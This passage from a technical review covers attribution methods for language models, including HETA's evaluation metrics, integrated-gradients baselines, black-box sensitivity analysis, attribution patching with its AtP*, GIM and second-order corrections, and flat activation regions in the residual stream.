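Pramanik and colleagues also built a test set of 2,000 passages in which they knew where the answer was. Each passage joins part of a story to some science text and ends with a question about the science. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a winter storm, and the next sentence explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves. The question is where in the plant photosynthesis takes place. A good method should give high scores to the science sentence and low scores to the story.

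Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, marked the tokens needed to answer each question, and Pramanik and colleagues kept the tokens that both had marked. Two human experts checked 200 passages. About 93% of the kept tokens were correct, and they covered about 88% of the tokens the experts considered necessary.

These labels mark what a reader would need, which may differ from what the model used. A language model may have learned in training that photosynthesis happens in leaves, and so answer without using the passage. The science text also always comes second, so a method that favoured recent tokens would do well.

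The metric, called Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), is

DSA = total score of the marked science tokens − total score of the story tokens

Pramanik and colleagues state that they first normalise the scores to sum to 1 over the passage. HETA's scores cannot be negative, so its DSA must lie between −1 and 1, reaching 1 only if all the credit goes to marked tokens. The reported results are much higher than 1.

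| Method | Reported DSA across four models |
|---|---|
| HETA | 4.25 to 5.10 |
| ReAgent | 3.35 to 3.78 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.41 to −0.28 |
| Attention rollout | −0.52 to −0.39 |

HETA's figures are above 1, which is impossible under the stated definition because HETA has no negative scores. A method with negative scores could score above 1, for example with 3 on the science and −2 on the story. Either the normalisation was different or the figures are wrong.

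The main faithfulness results have a similar problem. They use Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Huang and Chan (2026) define in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Both measures randomly replace token embeddings with zeros. Soft-NS tends to keep the high-scoring tokens and measures how well the prediction is preserved, while Soft-NC tends to remove them and measures how much the prediction changes. Both divide their result by the change from zeroing the whole prompt.

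Under these definitions, Soft-NS lies between 0 and 1, but Pramanik and colleagues report values of 2.04 to 2.60 for HETA and negative values for several other methods. Soft-NC can exceed 1 but cannot be negative, yet they report −1.48 for attention rollout on one model. An unstated rescaling might explain these values and could leave the ranking of the methods unchanged. But without knowing the scale, one can't treat the difference between HETA's Soft-NC of 10.3 and integrated gradients' 1.87 as a fivefold improvement.

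Standard deletion and insertion tests on the same model and dataset gave much smaller differences. HETA scored 0.60 for deletion and 0.51 for insertion, compared with 0.52 and 0.42 for integrated gradients. The best rival method, GiLOT, scored 0.59 and 0.49. HETA probably ranks tokens better than integrated gradients, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline results.

### What stands for a missing word

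Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. People often use a list of zeros or the embedding of the padding token, which fills out shorter texts so they can be processed together with longer ones. Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary language models never learn to treat either as missing information. The model's response may then show how it handles a strange input instead of how much it relied on the word.

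Deleting the token avoids strange embeddings but shifts every later word to an earlier position and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing it with another word keeps the sentence intact but adds new information. For example, changing the day in a sentence to get "The meeting is on Friday" does not show what the model would predict without a day.

Madsen and colleagues' solution, from August 2026, is to train a model that can represent missing tokens. To train this model, Steerling-8B, they replace a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from none to all, with a special mask token, and the model learns to predict the originals. It therefore learns to treat the mask's embedding as "no information at this position". An ordinary language model has no equivalent because it learns only to predict the next token from the complete text before it.

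Madsen and colleagues score each token using integrated gradients along the straight line from the mask's embedding to the token's own. They trained the model only on the two ends of this line, although they describe the whole line as a path of states on which they trained it. Training uses either the mask or a real token, never a blend of 40% mask and 60% "Tuesday", so the mask baseline ensures only that the path starts from an input the model saw in training.

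If all the tokens start as masks and move along their paths together, two equivalent mentions of a fact can share the credit, as in the two-input network. If one token moves while the others stay at their actual values, completeness makes its score equal to the effect of masking that token alone. One extra run of the model would measure that effect directly, without blended embeddings, but it would miss a fact stated twice.

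A mask also carries some information because it marks where a word is missing, and a model trained to fill gaps may predict that word from the rest of the sentence. Masking a predictable word may therefore have little effect even if the model used it in the original prompt.

An ordinary language model would need further training before anyone could use the mask as a baseline, and the explanations would then describe the retrained model instead of the original. Madsen and colleagues say their approach can work with such fine-tuning, but with weaker guarantees than when it is used from the start of training. The loss in ability seems moderate. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

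### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan found that a method can do well on the soft tests simply by giving tokens high scores. A token's score sets its chance of being kept, so a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and achieved a Soft-NS of 0.132, better than every established method in the comparison. Plain gradients kept 21 words, with a Soft-NS of 0.087, and integrated gradients kept 18, with a Soft-NS of 0.089.

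Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 keep 65% of the tokens on average. Squaring them gives 0.81 and 0.16, which keeps about 49% without changing the order of the scores. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

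The table shows the paper's results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, averaged over five datasets of reviews, questions, stories and biographies. Grad-ELLM is the paper's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Method | Keeping high-scoring tokens | Removing high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
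| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |

Gradient methods clearly beat random scores at finding words that preserve the prediction, though no method was consistently best. They were hardly better than random scores, and sometimes worse, at finding words whose removal changes the prediction. In one of two smaller models, plain gradients did better than random scores on the removal test (0.878 to 0.779), and in the other they did worse (0.490 to 0.499).

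Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Redundancy could explain part of the weak removal results. A film review often gives its verdict several times, so removing a few of the words that matter still leaves plenty of evidence.

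Huang and Chan also ran a version with the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text. Plain gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT then did well at preserving the prediction. Normally, zeroing words causes a large, nonlinear shift in the model's attention. Holding the weights fixed makes the network closer to linear, so it makes sense that gradients would do better.

### The case for local derivatives

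In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) defend local derivatives on practical grounds. Their methods score every token in one backward pass. For one example on an ordinary workstation graphics card, this took 0.027 seconds, less than half as long as the forward pass.

They start from the final hidden state y, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its next-token scores. For a token with embedding xₜ, the Jacobian Jₜ contains the derivative of every number in y with respect to every number in xₜ. They choose a direction v in the space of hidden states and define

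influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

This is the largest movement along v that a small change to the embedding can cause, per unit of change. The choice of v determines what the score explains:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises one word's raw score. The result is the length of that score's gradient, which is ordinary gradient saliency.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement changes the whole predicted distribution most.
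- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, which controls how concentrated the prediction is.

In one example, Semantic Scope traced a Llama model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South".

Fisher Scope has to deal with a zero gradient of a different kind. KL divergence between the original prediction and a changed one is never negative, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The original input is therefore always a minimum, and the first derivative there is zero for every token, however important. For a small change δ, the leading term is

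KL ≈ ½ δᵀ(JₜᵀFJₜ)δ

where F is a matrix calculated from the predicted probabilities and the weights that turn y into token scores. This is second-order information about the prediction, but it requires only first derivatives of the network, so it avoids most of HETA's cost. It still describes only small changes.

Liu and colleagues then tested these local scores against large changes. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. In 10 of the 12 model-task combinations, the best of their methods significantly outperformed the better of gradient times input and integrated gradients.

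Picking the best method on each side after seeing the results makes that count hard to interpret, and many of the margins were small. The results for plain gradients are more informative. Semantic Scope beat integrated gradients in seven of the 12 combinations and always scored at least three times as high as a random ranking. On the last-word task with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a random ranking scored 0.23, integrated gradients 0.69, Semantic Scope 1.16 and Fisher Scope 1.17.

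Liu and colleagues conclude that local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for causal relevance. Their results support this for the highest-ranked tokens, at least when relevance means the effect of zeroing them. The test provides much less evidence about low-ranked tokens because it never removes them to check that the prediction stays the same, so it could miss an important word that received a low score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods describe a linear approximation near the input.

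These results may differ from Huang and Chan's removal results partly because the texts differ. The last-word passages were designed so that people need clues from across the passage to guess the word, and they may therefore contain less repetition than film reviews. The tests also measure different things, since Liu and colleagues follow one correct word while Huang and Chan compare whole distributions.

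### Swapping words without access to the model

Many commercial models can't be differentiated by their users at all, because the company provides only the text of the answers. Rauba and colleagues designed Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) for this case. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to answer the original prompt many times.
2. Swap one token for a close neighbour, found with a separate embedding model if necessary, and collect another set of answers.
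3. Convert all the answers into embeddings that represent their meaning.
4. Compare the similarity between the two sets with the variation within each set.
5. Repeat for other neighbours and other tokens, and average the results for each token.

Repeated answers are necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. Comparing meanings avoids counting "We suggest radiation therapy" and "Radiation therapy is suggested" as different advice. In one example, a request for legal advice, the method showed that the answers depended on a person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

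DBSA makes real changes to the text, but it requires many answers from the model. A 200-token prompt takes about 12,000 answers if each token has three neighbours and each changed prompt is answered 20 times. Testing 200 irrelevant tokens with one neighbour each at the usual 5% significance threshold would also flag about ten of them by chance.

A nearest-neighbour swap also measures the effect of one particular replacement. If a prompt mentions "Tuesday" more than once, changing one mention to "Wednesday" creates a conflict, which may affect the answer even if deleting that mention would not. Swapping a word for a close synonym may have no effect even if the model depends on the word's meaning.

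ReAgent, one of the methods in the HETA comparison, uses another language model, RoBERTa, to suggest replacements that fit the sentence, which should make the text more natural. In Huang and Chan's tests on the two smaller models, it was still worse than plain gradients at preserving the prediction, although they had limited its number of trials to save time. Even with that limit, it took 17.5 seconds per film review on the Llama model, compared with 0.63 seconds for plain gradients.

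These swaps don't solve the problem of the repeated day if they alter one mention at a time. DBSA changes each occurrence of a word separately and averages the results. Trying every pair of tokens in a 200-token prompt would require 19,900 altered prompts. Changing every mention of the same word together, or removing whole sentences that state the same fact, requires far fewer prompts. In the meeting example, a single prompt with both mentions of "Tuesday" removed reveals the drop from 0.9997 to 0.119.

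## Estimating the effect of attention heads from gradients

Researchers also use gradients to score parts of the model itself, such as attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. Explaining how a model completes a sentence usually starts with finding the few heads that matter.

At each position in the text, a head calculates a query vector. It also has a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives an attention score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these attention weights. The query and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and the values determine what it copies.

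### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activation with one from another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs and two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The first run uses the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the model's activations. The second uses the Colosseum prompt and gives the normal answer, "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but inserts one saved activation and recalculates everything after it. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives causal tracing and interchange intervention as other names for the technique.

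Let a be the component's activation, a′ its replacement and M the measured output, such as the log-probability of the correct word. Then

effect = M(a′) − M(a)

This is occlusion inside the model, with the other prompt's activation as the baseline. Like occlusion, it needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat each neuron at each token as a separate component and count 2.7 billion to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

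### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, replaces all those runs with a linear estimate:

estimate = (a′ − a) · (gradient of M at a)

This method is gradient times input with a different baseline. It estimates the effects of all the components from one forward pass on each prompt and a single backward pass.

Researchers accept the approximation mainly because they use it to make a shortlist. They can patch the top-ranked components directly, so an estimate that is too high leads only to an extra run. The main danger is leaving an important component off the shortlist.

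The estimates often rank components well. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used them to prune connections between components, and found circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a task, better than earlier automated methods did. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with several alternatives, including patching random groups of components, and found that attribution patching identified the important components with the least computation. They expect it to work best for small components such as single heads and neurons, because the model's response to small changes is closer to linear. They are less confident about whole layers.

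### A saturated softmax

Suppose a head has attention scores of 10 and 0 for two positions. Softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.99995, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is 0.000045. If patching the first position's key lowers its score by 10, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.00045. But the two scores are now equal, so the weight actually falls by 0.5, about 1,100 times as much. A key that can halve the head's attention to a position could therefore rank near the bottom of the shortlist.

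Kramár and colleagues found many such errors in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. Many of the components whose estimated rank was far below their true rank were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights.

Their improved method, AtP*, recalculates the softmax with the new query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after it:

estimate = sum over positions of (new weight − old weight) × (slope of M with respect to that weight)

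In the example, the recalculation uses the true change of 0.5. It takes little computation because it doesn't rerun the rest of the model. Replacing one key changes only one score for each query, so the weights of the other positions all change by the same factor. With this shortcut, correcting every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. The method still uses a linear approximation for everything after the attention weights.

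### Effects that cancel

AtP* also addresses a second cause of missed components. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 25%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the component is missed.

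The remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates the estimate each time and averages the absolute values. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, and blocking any other gives 0. The formula divides the sum by 11 rather than 12 to allow for the component's own layer, which gives 0.09. This is less than half the true effect, but the component no longer scores zero. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results nearly halves the computation.

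There is less evidence for cancellation than for saturation. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that GradDrop helped most. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation occurred. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

Cancellation also depends on the prompts, so GradDrop helped less in averages over many prompts. The paper recommends the full method for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, it recommends only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. It tests how well the methods rank components, but not whether the estimated effects are the right size.

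No correction guarantees that the shortlist is complete. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components to get a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the shortlist missed.

### Attention self-repair

A head can also have small gradients because it attends to several positions that carry the same information. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this "attention self-repair" in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. It can happen when a prompt states a fact twice, as in the meeting example, which mentions "Tuesday" twice.

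Suppose a head gives three positions attention weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The first two values each contribute 1 to the output per unit of weight, and the third contributes 0, so the output is 0.99. If we remove the first position by making its score very low, softmax moves almost all its weight to the second, and the output falls only to 0.98. Removing both positions lowers it to 0.

The slope with respect to a single score is similarly small. Let sⱼ be the weight of position j and gⱼ the slope of the output with respect to that weight. Then

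slope for score j = sⱼ × sum over other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If two positions contribute equally, their term is zero. In the example, only the third position's term remains, so the slope for the first score is 0.495 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.005, even though the slope with respect to the first weight is 1. More generally, Edin and colleagues prove that if all positions with weights above a threshold ε contribute equally, then for any such position j, the slope for its score is at most ε × sⱼ times the summed differences between its contribution and those of the remaining positions. The slope therefore approaches zero as ε does.

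Self-repair is therefore a case of redundancy, unlike the saturated softmax. The small gradient is roughly accurate for each single change, because patching either score alone has almost no effect.

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and made nearly equal contributions. They found cases in every input, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

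Their method, GIM, changes backpropagation in three ways:

- It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more equal. At the temperature they chose, 2, the example's weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The slope for the first score rises from 0.005 to 0.031, or 0.015 after dividing by the temperature.
- It treats the scale factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Normally, shrinking one component's contribution causes the model to scale up the others, which partly hides the effect.
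- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 gives a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections in a model, replaces the others and measures how much of the model's performance remains. GIM averaged 2.13 on this benchmark, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for attribution patching. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM and integrated gradients did about equally well.

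The higher softmax temperature probably explains little of this gain. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and tested how well the method ranked words in prompts, using five models and six datasets. Averaged over all 30 combinations, comprehensiveness (the drop in output after removing the top-ranked words) was 0.67 for the full method, 0.66 without the higher temperature, 0.55 without the normalisation change and 0.36 without the halving. The higher temperature may matter more for finding circuits, but they did not run this comparison for that task.

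### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ = a′ − a is the change in a component's activation and H is the Hessian of M with respect to that activation, then

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second is the leading part of its error, and Zhang and Wang use it in two ways. They add it to the estimate as a correction, and they also divide its size by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score:

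reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |gradient · δ|

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. A score near 1 means the omitted term is about as large as the estimate. The score requires no patching, so users can calculate it first and correct only the estimates for components with high scores.

Like HETA, the correction avoids building the full Hessian. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the gradient's dot product with δ to give Hδ. The dot product of Hδ with δ is the number needed.

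The correction improves the estimate for a GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens (layer 4, head 11). When the task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the head's true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of all the heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The reliability score is 1.32, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. That could be enough to put the head on a shortlist, although the corrected estimate is still only about half the true effect.

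The score gives many false alarms when used to flag components with large errors. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides δ into five equal parts and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each.

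| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The five-step version produced the largest improvement reported for Llama-3.1-8B, 82% on the names task. On factual prompts, the same method reduced the model's error by only 8%.

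### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the component and that local corrections miss it. Kramár and colleagues traced many missed components to the softmax immediately after them. The two groups mostly measured different things, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict.

Zhang and Wang patched each head at its output, after its softmax, so a saturated softmax inside that head cannot affect the estimate. Any softmax in a later layer is downstream of the patch. Their results for heads therefore don't show how accurate the estimate is for queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues found the problem.

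Their direct comparison of local and network curvature used neurons, which apply an activation function f to an input z. Across three model families, the whole network's curvature with respect to z was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, f″(z), and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using f″(z) to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%.

This comparison leaves out a factor. By the chain rule,

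curvature of M with respect to z = M′ × f″(z) + M″ × f′(z)²

where M′ and M″ are the slope and curvature of M with respect to the neuron's output. The local part of the error depends on M′ × f″(z), and M′ varies from neuron to neuron. The correlation with f″(z) alone could therefore be close to zero even if the local part were the larger one.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the error is often local. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, because the function turns the replacement input into the replacement output. But in Pythia-2.8B, attribution patching had a median error of 35.4% when applied before the function and 6.2% when applied after it. The only additional step in the first case is the neuron's own activation function, so most of the error there was local.

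Zhang and Wang also compared the corrections on heads in Pythia-410M. The error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for the second-order correction. This is weak evidence against AtP*, because the test used head outputs and AtP*'s softmax correction applies to queries and keys. They also had to rebuild AtP* from its description, and their account of GradDrop does not match the original.

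The best-supported view is that the main source of error depends on where the patch is made. For queries and keys, it is often the softmax that follows, and for a neuron's input, it is usually the activation function. For a head's output, the error can come only from the rest of the network.

### When a second-order correction fails

The correction works if the network's response is close to a parabola over the whole change. The remainder grows with the cube of the change δ, so doubling δ can make it eight times as large. On Pythia-410M, one correction more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to changes too large for the approximation.

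A saturated softmax should also defeat it, since curvature almost vanishes along with the slope. For the scores of 10 and 0, the estimates are:

| Estimate | Change in the first weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.00045 |
| One second-order correction | −0.0027 |
| Five steps | −0.45 |
| Actual change | −0.50 |

One correction makes the estimate six times as large, but it still misses more than 99% of the change. The reliability score, about 5, correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, even though the correction cannot fix it. Five steps work much better because the later ones start where the softmax is no longer flat.

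Integrating the gradient along one head's path gives the head's exact effect if there are enough points. In the experiments, however, adding points didn't remove the error. On the names task with Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. This may be because the estimates and the reference measurements weren't of exactly the same change.

The Hessian correction also has a compute problem. According to Zhang and Wang, it takes about three times as much compute as attribution patching. They get this figure by calculating the corrections for all components together, but multiplying the Hessian by all the changes at once means that each component's correction includes its interactions with every other component. Isolating one component's term takes a separate product, while patching that component directly takes only one forward pass.

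In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured the difference. One product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches. The results below are for the names task on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Errors are totals, given as a percentage of the total true effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
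|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Second-order correction for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Exact patching of top-ranked neurons | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Exact patching plus a shared correction | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction took longer than patching every neuron and removed only about a tenth of the error. For the much simpler shared correction, Zhang and colleagues patch a sample of 64 neurons and add the median error of those neurons' estimates to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. This works because the errors on a given prompt often have the same sign. They use the remaining 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. Across three tasks, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with patching only the neurons with the largest estimates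 for the same amount of time.

### Patching several components together

These corrections all aim to match the effect of patching one component, but patching one component at a time can miss redundant components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single patches miss in a simplified case. A cubic polynomial in two activations, x and y, has ten terms, and three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) contain both. If one activation stays at zero while the other changes, those three terms have no effect, so single patches miss 30% of the possible terms. In a cubic with five activations, they miss 71%.

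This matters for finding circuits, because the benchmark replaces many connections together. The table combines results from Zhang and Wang and from Edin and colleagues. Higher scores are better. The last column shows scores for patching each connection exactly, one at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Five-step correction | GIM | Exact single patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
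| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.33 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 | 2.15 | 3.54 | Not reported |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.97 | 2.52 | Not reported |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 | 1.94 | 2.36 | Not reported |

The two papers report nearly the same scores for attribution patching except on the science questions, where Edin and colleagues report 1.08. Small differences in that row therefore mean little. GIM did much better than exact single patches on both Qwen tasks. But Zhang and Wang found that GIM predicted the effect of patching one head significantly worse than plain attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks.

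GIM is designed to estimate what happens when several redundant attention scores change together, so it should do better at finding circuits than at predicting the effects of single patches. But Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes every change affects all the interacting scores, which may be false for some inputs and models. For a component in an early layer, the number of paths to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth, so it is hard to predict which scores a change will reach.

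## Flat regions inside language models

Attribution patching uses the slope at one activation to predict the effect of a large change. Several groups have instead measured a language model's output throughout such a change. The output often barely moves at first, then changes abruptly, then levels off, so the slope at the start can be a poor predictor of the full effect.

These experiments alter the residual stream, a running list of numbers that the model keeps for each position in the text. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads it and adds its own results:

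new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

Unlike attention, the feedforward block processes each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the residual stream is just the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added, and does no processing itself. Information stays in it unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model calculates its next-token scores from the vector at the final position.

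### From one prompt to another in 50 steps

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) compares prompts that differ only in their last word. One pair is "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Qwen2-0.5B's most likely next word was "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second.

Let A and B be the two prompts' residual-stream vectors at the last word, after the first layer. Janiak and colleagues reran the first prompt with A replaced by

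A + α(B − A)

for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. Each time, they measured how far the last layer's output had moved from its original value, as a fraction of the distance it moved at α = 1.

For "very" and "in", the curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between. The gap between the raw scores of "quiet" and "a" changed in much the same way, so the jump reflected a change in the model's prediction. For another pair, "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", the curve was nearly straight.

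Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains "stable regions", and that similar prompts tend to share one. The curves show only fractions of the total change, so a straight line is compatible with a flat region. If "mist" and "dust" lead to similar outputs, the total change may be small and spread evenly along the path between them.

The start of each curve shows how well a gradient would predict the size of the output change. For small α, the output moves by about α × ‖J(B − A)‖, where J is the Jacobian of the last layer's output with respect to the inserted vector. The curve's initial slope is therefore the size of the change the gradient predicts for the full move from A to B, divided by the size of the actual change. An initial slope of 0.1 would mean that the predicted change is only a tenth as large as the actual change.

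Janiak and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so the flat stretches are learned. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models make finer distinctions between similar prompts.

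Similarity of meaning may explain less of this than the "mist" example suggests. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs of unrelated passages with the straightest curves consistently ended in the same token, such as "the", while the pairs with the steepest jumps ended in different tokens. After only one layer, the vector at the last position probably still depends mostly on the last token, so the vectors for two passages ending in "the" would start close together.

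The flat regions are much larger than the linear pieces of a network. Moving between two prompts usually crossed one region boundary, but hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign.

### Where the flatness comes from

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, recorded the curve after each layer of GPT-2 Large and found that every layer made the flat ends flatter and the jump sharper. The number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most. For example, if each of 35 layers shrank a small deviation by 10%, only 2.5% of it would remain.

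They then repeated the experiment while holding some of the model's internal outputs fixed. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect on the curve, but fixing the feedforward outputs removed the flat stretches. Softmax saturation, which can also produce flat stretches, was not the main cause here. Layer normalisation was not essential, since a version of the model without it gave nearly the same curves.

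The derivatives of the feedforward blocks fit this account. Their overall size was low on the flat stretches and spiked at the jump. However, this measure combines sensitivity in every direction, including those in which the activation was not moving.

Flatness also depends on starting from an activation the model would really produce. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) turned GPT-2 Small's activations in random directions, and the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors instead, the predictions began to change immediately. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested more realistic artificial activations, built from directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few components. It found that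 these had no flat region either.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that turning an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than turning it in a random direction. According to a later note on their post, much of this difference may come from how they chose the random directions.

### Turning towards a concept

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran a stricter test, checking whether a model responds more readily to a change along one meaningful direction than to a change of the same size split between two. Researchers often call the concepts behind such directions "features", but these are internal to the model, unlike the parts of an input that a saliency map scores.

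To find a direction for gender, they averaged the differences between activations for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 directions in this way, for concepts such as wealth and verb tense and for various human and programming languages. They then turned an activation a towards a direction d by an angle θ:

a(θ) = cos θ × a + sin θ × ‖a‖ × d

Here d has length 1 and is perpendicular to a, so the activation's length stays the same. They made the change at layer 2 and measured how far the second-to-last layer's activation moved, taking the median over 30 short texts.

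The "plateau-breaking angle" is the smallest angle at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the smaller of their two maximum responses, so the output has already moved substantially by this angle.

For a mixture of two directions, let u be the amount of one direction at the breaking point, divided by the amount needed to break the plateau with that direction alone. Let v be the same ratio for the other. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent p in

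uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

If p is 2 and both directions are equally effective alone, an even mixture breaks the plateau at the same total size as either one. If p is higher, the mixture must be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). For very large p, each direction has an independent threshold, and the mixture must be 41% larger. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, with the extra size calculated from the median exponent.

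| Directions | Mean exponent | Median exponent | Extra size needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and languages | 2.42 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Most active sparse-autoencoder directions | 2.28 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
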